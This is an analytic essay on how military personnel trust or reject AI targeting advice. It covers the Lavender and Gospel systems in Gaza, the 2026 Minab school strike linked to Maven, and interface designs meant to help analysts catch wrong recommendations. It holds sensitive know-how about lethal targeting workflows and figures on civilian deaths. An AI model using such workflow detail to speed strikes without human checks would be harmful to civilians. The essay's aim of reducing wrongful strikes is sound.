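Suppose *b* is 10 and *h* is 20. With no expected harm to bystanders, an officer should approve a strike if the target is at least 67% likely to be genuine. If the expected harm is 5, the threshold rises to 83%. An officer who applies these thresholds equally to human and AI recommendations, and thinks human intelligence is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, will approve both strikes in the first case but only the human-recommended one in the second. If more detail about the evidence raises the officer's confidence in the AI's target to 90%, the officer will approve both in the second case too.

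Showing people the harm they might cause does not always make them resist a machine's advice. Participants in the drone experiments saw pictures of civilian victims and still usually deferred to the robot, though in their task holding fire was also risky. When an experiment presents harm only as a consequence of striking, caution and rejection of the advice lead to the same choice, so researchers can mistake one for the other.

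The studies also differed in time pressure, and this difference is the hardest to assess from them. The Australian trainees had to react within a 20-second clip, while the senior American officers filled in a questionnaire. According to Defense One, the cadet study's researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty advice, but a survey could not put the cadets in battle.

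Hesitation seen in a study may also disappear in real operations. War on the Rocks mentions politically contested reports that people who used the Lavender system spent little time reviewing the strikes it proposed. If the reports are accurate, they need not contradict the Israeli experiments, because someone may think hard about a few simulated strikes while researchers watch and much less about the fiftieth real strike of a shift.

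Most of these experiments also gave participants a target or scene and asked for a decision about it. In practice, software may filter which targets anyone considers. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), in the same magazine, describes a commander with only minutes to act whose screen highlights a single building, so the AI has narrowed the options before the commander starts to weigh them.

### When rejecting advice is an error

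A lower approval rate for AI advice than for human advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI's recommendations were at least as reliable. Even then, participants reasoned poorly only if they had some way to know the AI was that reliable.

Suppose two units each receive 100 AI recommendations, 80 of them correct, and each approves 60. Both units also approve 80 out of 100 human recommendations. A researcher who compares only these approval rates would find the same "aversion" to AI in both units.

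| | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 20 |
| Unit B | 20 | 40 |

Unit A's caution prevents 20 attacks on the wrong target but makes it miss 20 genuine targets, a trade-off many commanders would accept. Unit B's caution makes it miss 40 genuine targets and prevents no mistakes. Researchers need to know which recommendations were correct to tell the two apart. The cadet study recorded that, but its figures for aversion probably include cases in which the AI and the cadet agreed. The Australian study also had a correct answer for each clip, but its published model does not separate trainees who rejected correct labels from those who rejected incorrect ones.

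A soldier may also have good reasons to treat the same advice differently when it comes from a machine. An intelligence officer has a record and a reputation, and can answer questions such as "Who saw him there, and when?" A new system may have no record that the soldier can consult. In that case, the soldier discounts its advice because information is missing, and should discount it less as the information arrives. The Israeli participants' response to more detail is consistent with this explanation, but also with the possibility that details persuade people whether or not they are relevant.

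Two comments from Lushenko's respondents show the difference between caution and aversion. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Test results could satisfy the first officer. The second could still rely on a good system despite some doubt, but refusing its advice even after it had proved better than the alternative would be algorithm aversion.

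The harm from rejecting good advice depends on the job. Shereshevsky points out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so an officer who declines to bomb a real weapons store has broken no rule and may be able to strike it later. An air-defence crew that dismisses a correct missile warning may not get another chance. Reluctance to follow AI advice could therefore protect civilians when officers are choosing targets, but lead to soldiers' deaths when a crew is defending against missiles.

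Officers' reluctance to accept AI advice may not reduce the number of attacks if the software produces far more targets than people did. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Officers who approved 80% of the human-led list would attack 80 targets a year. If they were warier of the AI and approved only 40% of its list, they would attack 7,300 a year.

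## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to produce targets much faster than staff could by hand. The dispute over Gaza is largely about how long people spent on each recommendation. In Iran, missiles hit a primary school that an American military database still listed as part of a naval base, and the dispute is about why nobody who reviewed the target noticed the error.

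### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which reportedly marks people as likely members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and contributing nothing except approval. According to the same accounts, the army had checked a sample of names and found the system right about 90% of the time. Early in the war, officers could reportedly accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

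The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender does. The two accounts could both be accurate about how people reviewed its output, because the officers described their own practice, which may not have followed the military's rules. Records of which files each reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than either account.

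Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they are weak evidence of individual bias. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. An army that assigns few reviewers and wants the list reviewed within weeks largely determines how long each review lasts. If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and whoever approved the system for general use accepted that error rate before any reviewer saw a name. A reviewer who approved a wrong name may have deferred to the machine, or may have had no other information to consult and a superior waiting for a decision.

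### The strike on the school in Minab

The American and Israeli war against Iran began on the morning of 28 February 2026. When staff at the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they called parents to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when missiles hit the building, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

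Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, estimates that at least 157 people died. Of the 157 it identified, 123 were children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Early accounts described three impacts on the compound, while later ones usually describe two missiles hitting the school.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. In June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." But a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). The article adds that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type used in the strike. The full report was still unpublished when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* appeared on 23 October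 2026. Senior officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, and some claims are better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The building was visibly a school | Satellite images and the school's website |
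| American missiles hit it | Preliminary inquiry, as officials described it, and photographs of missile fragments |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but target planners did not know | Unnamed officials who spoke to the Associated Press and to Bloomberg |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg |
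| Some staff relied too much on Maven | The same Bloomberg investigation; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |

Several newspapers have repeated the finding of over-reliance, but they credit Bloomberg and so do not independently confirm it. Bloomberg itself spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. The Associated Press supports the story of the lost note through its own source but does not mention AI.

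### How an old label survived

The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened, according to Just Security. Commercial satellite images from about 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still classified the building as military, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used that classification to prepare the strike.

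According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry.

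Accounts differ on what the analyst understood. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, whereas Bloomberg's sources described observations about changes to the site. A note identifying the building as a school would have been a strong reason to stop the strike, while one describing only new walls and entrances would have been a reason to look again, which a hurried reader might have explained away. The people preparing the strike apparently never saw the note, so it is not evidence that they ignored a warning.

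The targeting staff could have checked recent commercial images, and a search of public maps might have raised doubts. It is less clear what they did look at. *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that they used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, when the paint and football field were already visible from above. The images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, in which case the staff lacked the evidence they needed. It is also possible that the images did show the changes and someone mistook the school for a naval facility, perhaps because the site was labeled as one.

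The target then went through further human reviews, and confidence in the military label remained high throughout. The New Indian Express points out that the reviewers all worked from the same wrong premise. A military lawyer relying on the DIA's classification, for example, would have found no legal problem with attacking a naval facility.

The number of reviewers matters much less than what each of them checks. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets have an outdated label. If five reviewers check each target using independent evidence, and each has a 50% chance of catching an error, an error has about a 3% chance of getting past all five, so they will most likely catch all ten. If all five consult only the outdated record, they will catch none of the errors and all five will approve each of the ten targets.

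American targeting doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the intelligence on the school.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had to assess and approve these targets within days. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut some of this work from hours to minutes.

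The time pressure at Minab differed from that on the Vincennes, where Captain Rogers had only minutes to respond to what he thought was an attack. The school was a fixed building, and the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. No public evidence shows that the reviewers were frightened or exhausted, so the case is more useful for understanding the effects of workload and deadlines than those of fear.

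Cuts to civilian-protection staff removed another possible check. According to Michigan Public (2026), these teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, drew up "no-strike" lists of protected places, and suggested smaller weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by about 90%, and the team at Central Command reportedly went from ten people to one. If the team had five ten-hour days to review 1,000 targets, one person could spend three minutes on each, while ten people sharing the work could spend half an hour on each, long enough to compare a recent image with a public map.

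A full team might still have missed the school. The team's review was not mandatory, and Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he was there. The cuts then stopped his office's work on updating the list, which may have removed a chance to find an error that existed before the cuts.

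### What Maven contributed

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven processed the site under its old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day. In March, officials had told reporters that an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Both statements can be true, because the wrong label came from the database and Maven could then have ranked the building without creating the error.

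Officials have described Maven's general role differently. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of later Bloomberg reporting, cites Pentagon officials who stress that Maven does not select targets independently. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as selecting, since a ranked list influences which buildings a person considers even if the person makes the decision. Claude, the language model then inside Maven, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it is not publicly known whether the school was one of them.

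In March, Just Security suggested that software could have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like the result of new analysis. A reviewer who took Maven's recommendation as new evidence that the building was military would have made a commission error. The suggestion depends on whether Maven used the old target codes without checking them.

Bloomberg's sources described something closer to an omission error. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence, which reflects the assumption that machines check their own inputs. They may therefore have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was current.

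A hypothetical example shows how much that assumption could matter. Suppose 5% of the records behind 1,000 targets are out of date, and staff believe that Maven flags 90% of such records. They should then conclude that a record without a warning has only about a 0.5% chance of being out of date, and expect about five outdated records to remain on the list. But if the software cannot detect outdated records at all, the chance is still 5% and all 50 remain. Staff could reason correctly from their mistaken belief and still decide that further checks were not worth the time.

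Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted by the Hindustan Times. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. They added that users can come to expect more of a system than the contract promises.

Palantir's denial is therefore compatible with the finding of over-reliance, because the software may have worked as specified while staff relied on it to do something else. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence. This suggests the earlier version did not do this well enough, though a company might make such a change after a disaster like this whatever the cause.

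### Were people and databases at fault?

Some critics think the focus on AI is a distraction. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that the main problem was the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. In The Intercept (2026), Bryant called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards."

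In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. Crootof attributes two deadly American strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, to confirmation bias, saying that operators read ambiguous information as evidence that their targets were lawful. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

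These cases show that people can make such errors without modern AI, but they do not show that AI made no difference at Minab. A system that ranks targets from an old database can pass on many bad entries in an afternoon, while an old map can lead to one bad strike. Crootof likewise warns that AI can increase the speed and scale of human errors.

Her account of the Vincennes also shows how easily people can shift blame to a machine. She describes automation bias as a primary cause and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but the crew supplied that label. Determining whether Maven misled its users also requires knowing where the label came from.

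The people giving accounts of Minab also have reasons to emphasise different causes. Palantir benefits if the public blames the data. An officer under investigation might rather admit to trusting the software than to failing to look, and officials who opposed the staff cuts have a reason to stress them. These motives don't make the accounts false, but outsiders have little chance to compare them with records because the inquiry is unpublished.

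### Individual bias or command decisions

Commanders and political leaders decided when the war would start, how many targets to hit on the first day, and how many people would review them. They could also require extra vetting. Each of these decisions affected how much checking an analyst could do. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) asks whether the pace of such operations leaves any room for meaningful verification. It reports Central Command's claim to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, spending 12 minutes on every target would take 200 reviewers working at once.

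An analyst who has three minutes per target may skip a check for lack of time rather than from bias or complacency. The organisation can still be checking far too little, but telling the analyst about automation bias would not provide more time for checks.

But the explanation based on command decisions does not rule out false beliefs about machines, because commanders can hold them too. A commander who thinks the software removes outdated entries could believe that a faster schedule is safe. The mistaken trust would then have led to an unsafe schedule before any analyst opened the file, and an investigation that looked for bias only among analysts would miss it. No public evidence shows whether this happened before the Minab strike, though it would fit the report that some staff expected too much of Maven.

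The Pentagon's investigators could test some of these explanations. They reportedly examined computer logs, which might show whether anyone opened a recent image of the site and how long each approver spent on the file. If the same staff also skipped recent images on days with few targets, habit or trust in the software would be a plausible cause. If they skipped the images only when the list was long, workload would be a better explanation. The investigators also interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but hindsight may have distorted their memories.

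According to EconoTimes, retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. If he is right, no machine acted alone, though Bloomberg never claimed one had. But that would not show whether the person looked at independent evidence or had time to do so.

A single disaster also cannot show whether Maven made targeting more or less accurate overall. The inquiry into the school began because of the result. Nobody has published how many other targets among the first 1,000 were mistaken, or a comparable figure for targets that staff chose without Maven.

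A large number of targets can make a disastrous mistake likely even if nobody's judgement gets worse. If staff wrongly approve one target in 500, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a campaign of 50 targets and about 86% in a campaign of 1,000.

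## Designing decision support that people can check under pressure

A campaign of 1,000 targets is safer when staff catch more of the wrong recommendations, and how many they catch depends partly on how the interface is designed. A designer can make analysts look at the evidence before they see the software's recommendation, put contrary evidence where they will notice it, or slow down decisions where a mistake could kill many people. Most of these features take time, so a feature that helps a doctor with no deadline may be useless to a crew with one minute to decide.

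### The Navy's display after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the programme developed and a test of it with experienced officers.

The researchers first observed officers using existing equipment in simulated missions. The officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, mixed up whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. An analysis of how officers size up a situation found that they used 87% of the information they exchanged to match events to familiar patterns, and another 12% to build a story that could explain events.

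The designers therefore mainly used pictures that an officer could read at a glance. One panel plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its path whenever an officer selects the aircraft. An arrow beside the altitude shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending, which officers previously had to work out from successive altitude readings.

A text panel helps with aircraft that fit no familiar pattern. It lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, what is unknown, and what an officer has to assume to accept that assessment. For Flight 655, the panel might have listed the Mode II reply and the pilot's silence as evidence of a threat, and the steady climb as evidence against one. It might also have listed the assumption that the Mode II reply came from this aircraft, which the crew needed to question.

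Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display in a simulator. Each team completed two scenarios with it and two without, and every scenario had many ambiguous contacts in a short time. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checkpoints, but not at the late one, when the threats may have been obvious without it. They also took significantly more of the defensive actions that the rules required against imminent threats, and spent less time passing basic data to one another by voice.

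These results cover action against real threats, which corresponds to the hit rate, but Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams attacked harmless aircraft, the mistake that led to the programme. The teams issued about as many warnings with the display as without it, so there is no sign that the display made them more aggressive, but this evidence is indirect.

The test also could not separate the effects of the individual panels. Officers thought the evidence panel would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, especially if they had time to read it. But in the simulator they mostly used the quick visual panels and found the text-based ones harder to use. A list of contrary evidence may therefore help an analyst who has several minutes, but a crew with one minute needs that evidence shown as a picture or an arrow.

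### A first judgement before the advice

Hiding the software's label until the analyst has recorded an answer should reduce anchoring, because the analyst has to judge the image without knowing the label. This requires only the time for a first look, which a careful analyst would take anyway.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Several tested whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people judged whether a defendant was guilty, and those who saw the AI's opinion first were more likely to side with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people advice about substituting ingredients in meals. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. Together, these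 three designs led to less reliance on wrong advice than simple explanations did, and worked about as well when the advice was right. Participants liked them less, so a military that chose software based on users' preferences might reject the safer designs.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Cabitza and colleagues tested both orders with radiologists and cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy overall, but also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own judgement, and when the AI agreed with them, they could later come to trust it too much.

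A commander might still prefer that analysts answer before seeing the AI's advice, even if this produces fewer right decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 recommendations are correct. Analysts who see the advice first follow 90% of the correct recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, while analysts who answer first follow 80% and 30%. Answering first produces 78 right decisions instead of 80, but analysts follow 6 wrong recommendations instead of 12.

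| | Right decisions | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Analyst first | 78 | 6 | 16 |

When operators answer before the AI does, they make half as many attacks on the wrong object but miss twice as many targets. That trade-off may be good for planned strikes but terrible for missile defence.

Time pressure can weaken the benefit of having people make a first judgement before they see the AI's advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Cao and colleagues limited how long 40 people had before and after the advice appeared. People with less time afterwards were drawn more strongly to the AI's answer, while people with more time beforehand trusted their own judgement more. A designer who adds a first-judgement step without adding time could therefore lose some of the benefit.

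### Asking for agreement afterwards

A screen that shows the advice and then makes the analyst click "agree" or "disagree" might seem like a similar safeguard. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) tested something close to this with 192 people, 43 of them students at a graduate school for military officers.

Participants saw 21 images that an AI had supposedly annotated. One group said whether they agreed with each annotation, and the other only acknowledged it. After a compulsory wait of 5 to 35 seconds, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future. Participants did not know that the AI was right 48% of the time.

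The group that gave an opinion was more willing to delegate. If a rating of 75 or more counts as a decision to delegate, the difference was largest after the 5-second wait, when that group's delegation rate was 46% and the other group's was 41%. The difference averaged about 2.6 percentage points across the seven waiting times, though at 20 seconds the other group delegated slightly more. Longer waits did not make people steadily more cautious.

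Humr and Canan interpret the difference using the law of total probability:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree).

After five seconds, the group that gave an opinion agreed with 71% of annotations. They delegated 60% of the time after agreeing and 14% after disagreeing, or 46% overall. If answering only revealed an opinion that people already held, the other group should also have delegated about 46% of the time. Humr and Canan explain the difference between the groups using a model in which answering a question changes a person's state of mind, with mathematics borrowed from quantum physics. A simpler possibility is that people who have just said they agree want to be consistent.

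The difference could also be due to chance. If each group had about 96 people who each rated three images per waiting time, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four points, even if all the ratings were independent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an "agree" button increases trust, but it gives no reason to think the button makes people more careful.

Participants agreed with about 76% of annotations from an AI that was right 48% of the time. Even if they accepted every correct annotation, they also accepted at least 28 of the 52 wrong ones in every 100. The images were deliberately ambiguous and nothing depended on the answers, so officers might do better in real work. Still, a record that an analyst clicked "agree" is not evidence that the analyst checked the annotation.

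### Where the evidence came from and how old it is

Showing the source and age of each piece of evidence corrects the assumption that the software has already removed outdated records. The Navy's prototype displayed how long ago each alert occurred instead of the clock time, because officers wanted that information and previously had to calculate it.

The screen should show when someone last observed what a building was, not when someone last edited or reviewed its record. Staff reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it, so a screen that displayed only the latest review date could have made the old label look current. If 2% of buildings change use each year, a label based on a one-year-old observation has a 2% chance of being outdated, while one based on a ten-year-old observation has about an 18% chance. If nobody recorded the observation date, the screen should display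 "date unknown", because a busy analyst may assume a blank space means there is no problem.

A date shows the analyst how old the information is, but not what has changed since. Reviewers with outdated information about the Minab site had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current satellite images with older ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A screen could show the latest image beside the one that first supported the label. An analyst can read a date in a second or two, but comparing two images might take 20 seconds, or longer if someone has to find the newer one.

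A single combined score makes it easier to skip the evidence behind it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which people choosing job candidates checked less when an AI gave one overall match score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, but a targeting score can hide more serious problems, such as an old image, or two reports that came from the same intercept and should count only once.

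### Confidence figures that match results

Calibrated confidence scores help analysts decide where to spend their time, because they can check the least certain recommendations first. If 200 past recommendations had a score of 90% and 140 of them proved correct, the screen should display 70% for similar cases.

An accuracy figure should come with the number of confirmed cases behind it. "Right in 18 of 20 similar cases this month" is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The software would also need to reset the count when the enemy changes its decoys or the supplier updates the model.

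A confidence score usually covers only part of the question. Suppose software assigns a 95% probability that an image shows the building described in a military record, and the record has an 18% chance of being outdated. If buildings with outdated records are never valid targets, the chance that this building is a valid target is 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78%. An analyst who sees only the 95% will be too confident even if that figure is accurate.

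In the 2009 combat-identification experiment, telling participants how reliable the device was brought their readiness to shoot more in line with its actual reliability. But feedback on how well calibrated people's trust was did not help in a study by Tatasciore and Loft, cited by Romeo and Conti, in which 160 undergraduates managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. People may be able to use information about a system's reliability but not feedback on their own trust.

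### When explanations increase misplaced trust

An explanation may help people check an AI's advice, but Romeo and Conti conclude that many explanations only give people another reason to believe it. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas. However, the overall differences between groups were not significant. A heatmap over a lorry's netting could similarly draw an analyst's eyes away from the people unloading sacks.

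Making an AI's explanations simpler or more detailed does not reliably help people check its advice. In a study of hiring decisions, complex explanations added to people's mental load. Very simple explanations were especially misleading to psychiatrists when the AI recommended the wrong antidepressant. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce automation bias in a strategy game or a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it. But the explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, so a unit that measured only speed and average accuracy could adopt explanations that make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

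Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more hopeful result when 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Romeo and Conti take it to mean that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking worth the effort. In a maze, checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much faster than finding a route yourself.

The military equivalent would be an explanation such as "launch rail visible at 14:02" that opens that frame of video, so the analyst can check for the rail within seconds. "Activity consistent with a missile unit" is harder to check. Language models can produce many vague explanations like this, and CSET warns that these models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

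The review is a limited guide to military screens because eleven of its studies concern healthcare and only five concern defence. It also excludes conference papers, where researchers publish much of their work on computer interfaces, and does not combine the results to estimate the size of the effects. The Israeli experiments do not make up for these limits, because the published accounts do not show whether more detail helped personnel reject wrong targets.

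### Prompts that give people a reason to doubt

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools for people who see contrary evidence but defer to the machine anyway. A reflection machine presents questions, such as "What else could this vehicle be?" A defeater gives them a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the basis of the recommendation, such as the image being seven years old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as a public map that lists a school at the same coordinates.

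A defeater probably suits a short deadline better than an open question, because the analyst can act on it immediately instead of having to find the evidence first. But a defeater can be wrong, and it can only draw on data the system can access.

Analysts might become as dependent on a reflection machine as on the original software. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller because a reflection machine presents questions rather than statements of fact. This is only partly convincing, since people also infer from the choice of questions what to worry about. An analyst who answers three questions about blast radius and none about the date of the image may assume that the date is fine.

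Repetition is a more practical problem. The fiftieth identical question of a shift is likely to get an automatic answer, and too many defeaters may lead people to ignore them all. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varied follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written. These may keep people engaged, but writing an answer takes longer than clicking a box. The researchers accept that reflection machines need at least a little spare time and do not suit decisions made within seconds. Air-defence crews could instead use them before an operation, when deciding which aircraft the software should treat as hostile.

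The case for both tools rests mainly on argument. Jovchevski and colleagues did not run a trial of either one, so there is no measure of how many wrong recommendations the tools would stop or how many correct ones they would delay.

### Checking the intelligence again in Maven

The tools that Palantir reportedly built after the Minab strike resemble defeaters. According to the Hindustan Times, a single unnamed source told Bloomberg that the tools look for factors that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. No test results for them are public.

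The value of a tool that flags outdated records depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the reviewers. Suppose reviewers miss half of all outdated records, and the tool also misses half when tested by itself. If both miss the same records, the tool catches nothing new. If their misses don't overlap at all, the tool catches every record the reviewers missed.

| Overlap between the reviewers' misses and the tool's | Outdated records that get past both, out of 100 |
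|---|---|
| The tool misses exactly the same records | 50 |
| Misses have a correlation of 0.77 | 44 |
| Misses are independent | 25 |

A second check does not need to be fully independent to be useful, but it adds nothing if it always fails in the same cases as the first. Researchers found a correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three language models. At that level of correlation, the tool would catch only six more outdated records per 100.

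A tool that checked only the official target database would probably have approved the Minab school as a target, because the error was in that database. To find the error, the tool would have needed access to the analyst's unlinked note from 2019, recent satellite images or public information about the school. It is not publicly known which of these sources the new tools can search.

Staff who already expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence may check even less now that it has a tool for the job. In the independent case above, the tool cuts the number of missed records from 50 to 25, but if reviewers stopped checking, the number would return to 50. A message such as "no problems found" would encourage them to stop. A message such as "Searched: target database. Not searched: images after 2019, public maps" would take two or three seconds to read and show the analyst what remained to check.

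### Friction that rises with potential harm

Extra steps on every recommendation would waste time on easy cases and teach people to click through them. A designer can reserve the slower checks for cases in which they are likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. If *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, *h* the harm of acting on a wrong recommendation and *c* the cost of the delay, the check is worthwhile when

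*q* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose *q* is 5%, *d* is 60% and *h* is 100, so the check prevents an average of 3 units of harm. If the target is a fixed building, a two-minute delay might cause only 0.1 units of harm, so the check is well worth making. If the target is an incoming missile, the same delay might cause 50 units. Air-defence crews therefore need designs that take almost no time to use, like the altitude arrow, and any slower checks have to happen before the attack.

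The software should set the amount of friction by estimating how many people might die if the target's label were wrong. Its usual estimate of civilian deaths may depend on that label. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval building, the estimate may be too low to trigger the extra steps. Old evidence, a large munition or a target that can safely wait could also trigger a check, because none of these depends on the label being right.

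CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adjust software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. This would let a headquarters work with fewer delays during an attack, but commanders may be most tempted to remove checks when the software is least reliable.

### What has been tested with military personnel under stress

Only the Navy's display has been tested with experienced military teams working under time pressure and compared with their usual equipment in the same test. But the teams were in a simulator, with no danger and no serious loss of sleep.

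| Feature | Evidence from military participants | Stress in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Visual history, altitude arrow and evidence panel | Eight Navy teams did better with the whole display | Many contacts in a short time |
| Judgement before advice | West Point cadets answered first, but no group saw the advice first | Time limits in a survey |
| Agreement after advice | 43 military students among 192 participants | Compulsory waits, no consequences |
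| More detail about the evidence | Israeli personnel treated AI and human advice more alike | Simulated strike decisions |

None of the trials described here tested evidence dates, calibrated confidence, reflection machines, defeaters or graded friction with soldiers under combat-like stress. Any design that uses them, including the one below, is a proposal that needs testing.

### One approval screen, step by step

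Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes a Pentagon presentation in which a user finishes selecting a target in Maven with a "few clicks". Suppose an old screen works like that, showing an analyst a vehicle marked "missile launcher", a score of 90% and an "approve" button. The analyst spends 20 seconds on it. A redesigned screen could handle the same vehicle as follows.

The analyst first sees the latest drone video without a label and chooses "launcher", "lorry", "something else" or "cannot tell". If every clip showed a vehicle that the software had flagged, the analyst could guess the software's answer, so one clip in ten shows a vehicle it did not flag. These clips may also reveal launchers that the software missed.

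The software then shows its label, with a confidence figure based on confirmed results. Beside the label, it lists the sources, the age of each observation and what it did not search. Reports with a common origin appear as one item.

The display next shows two short columns, with evidence for "launcher" on the left and evidence against it on the right. Each item links to the relevant image or report. A line underneath gives the main assumption, such as "the radio signal came from this vehicle".

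Most cases then go straight to a decision. But the analyst must check further if their first answer differed from the software's label, they chose "cannot tell", an important observation is old, or a wrong label could lead to many deaths. In these cases, the screen shows one specific reason for doubt and prompts the analyst to respond, then opens a source the software did not use, such as a patrol report.

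Finally, the analyst approves the target, rejects it or puts it on hold. If time runs out, the target goes on hold. The times below are estimates.

| Step | Added seconds | Which cases |
|---|---|---|
| First look without the label | 20 | All |
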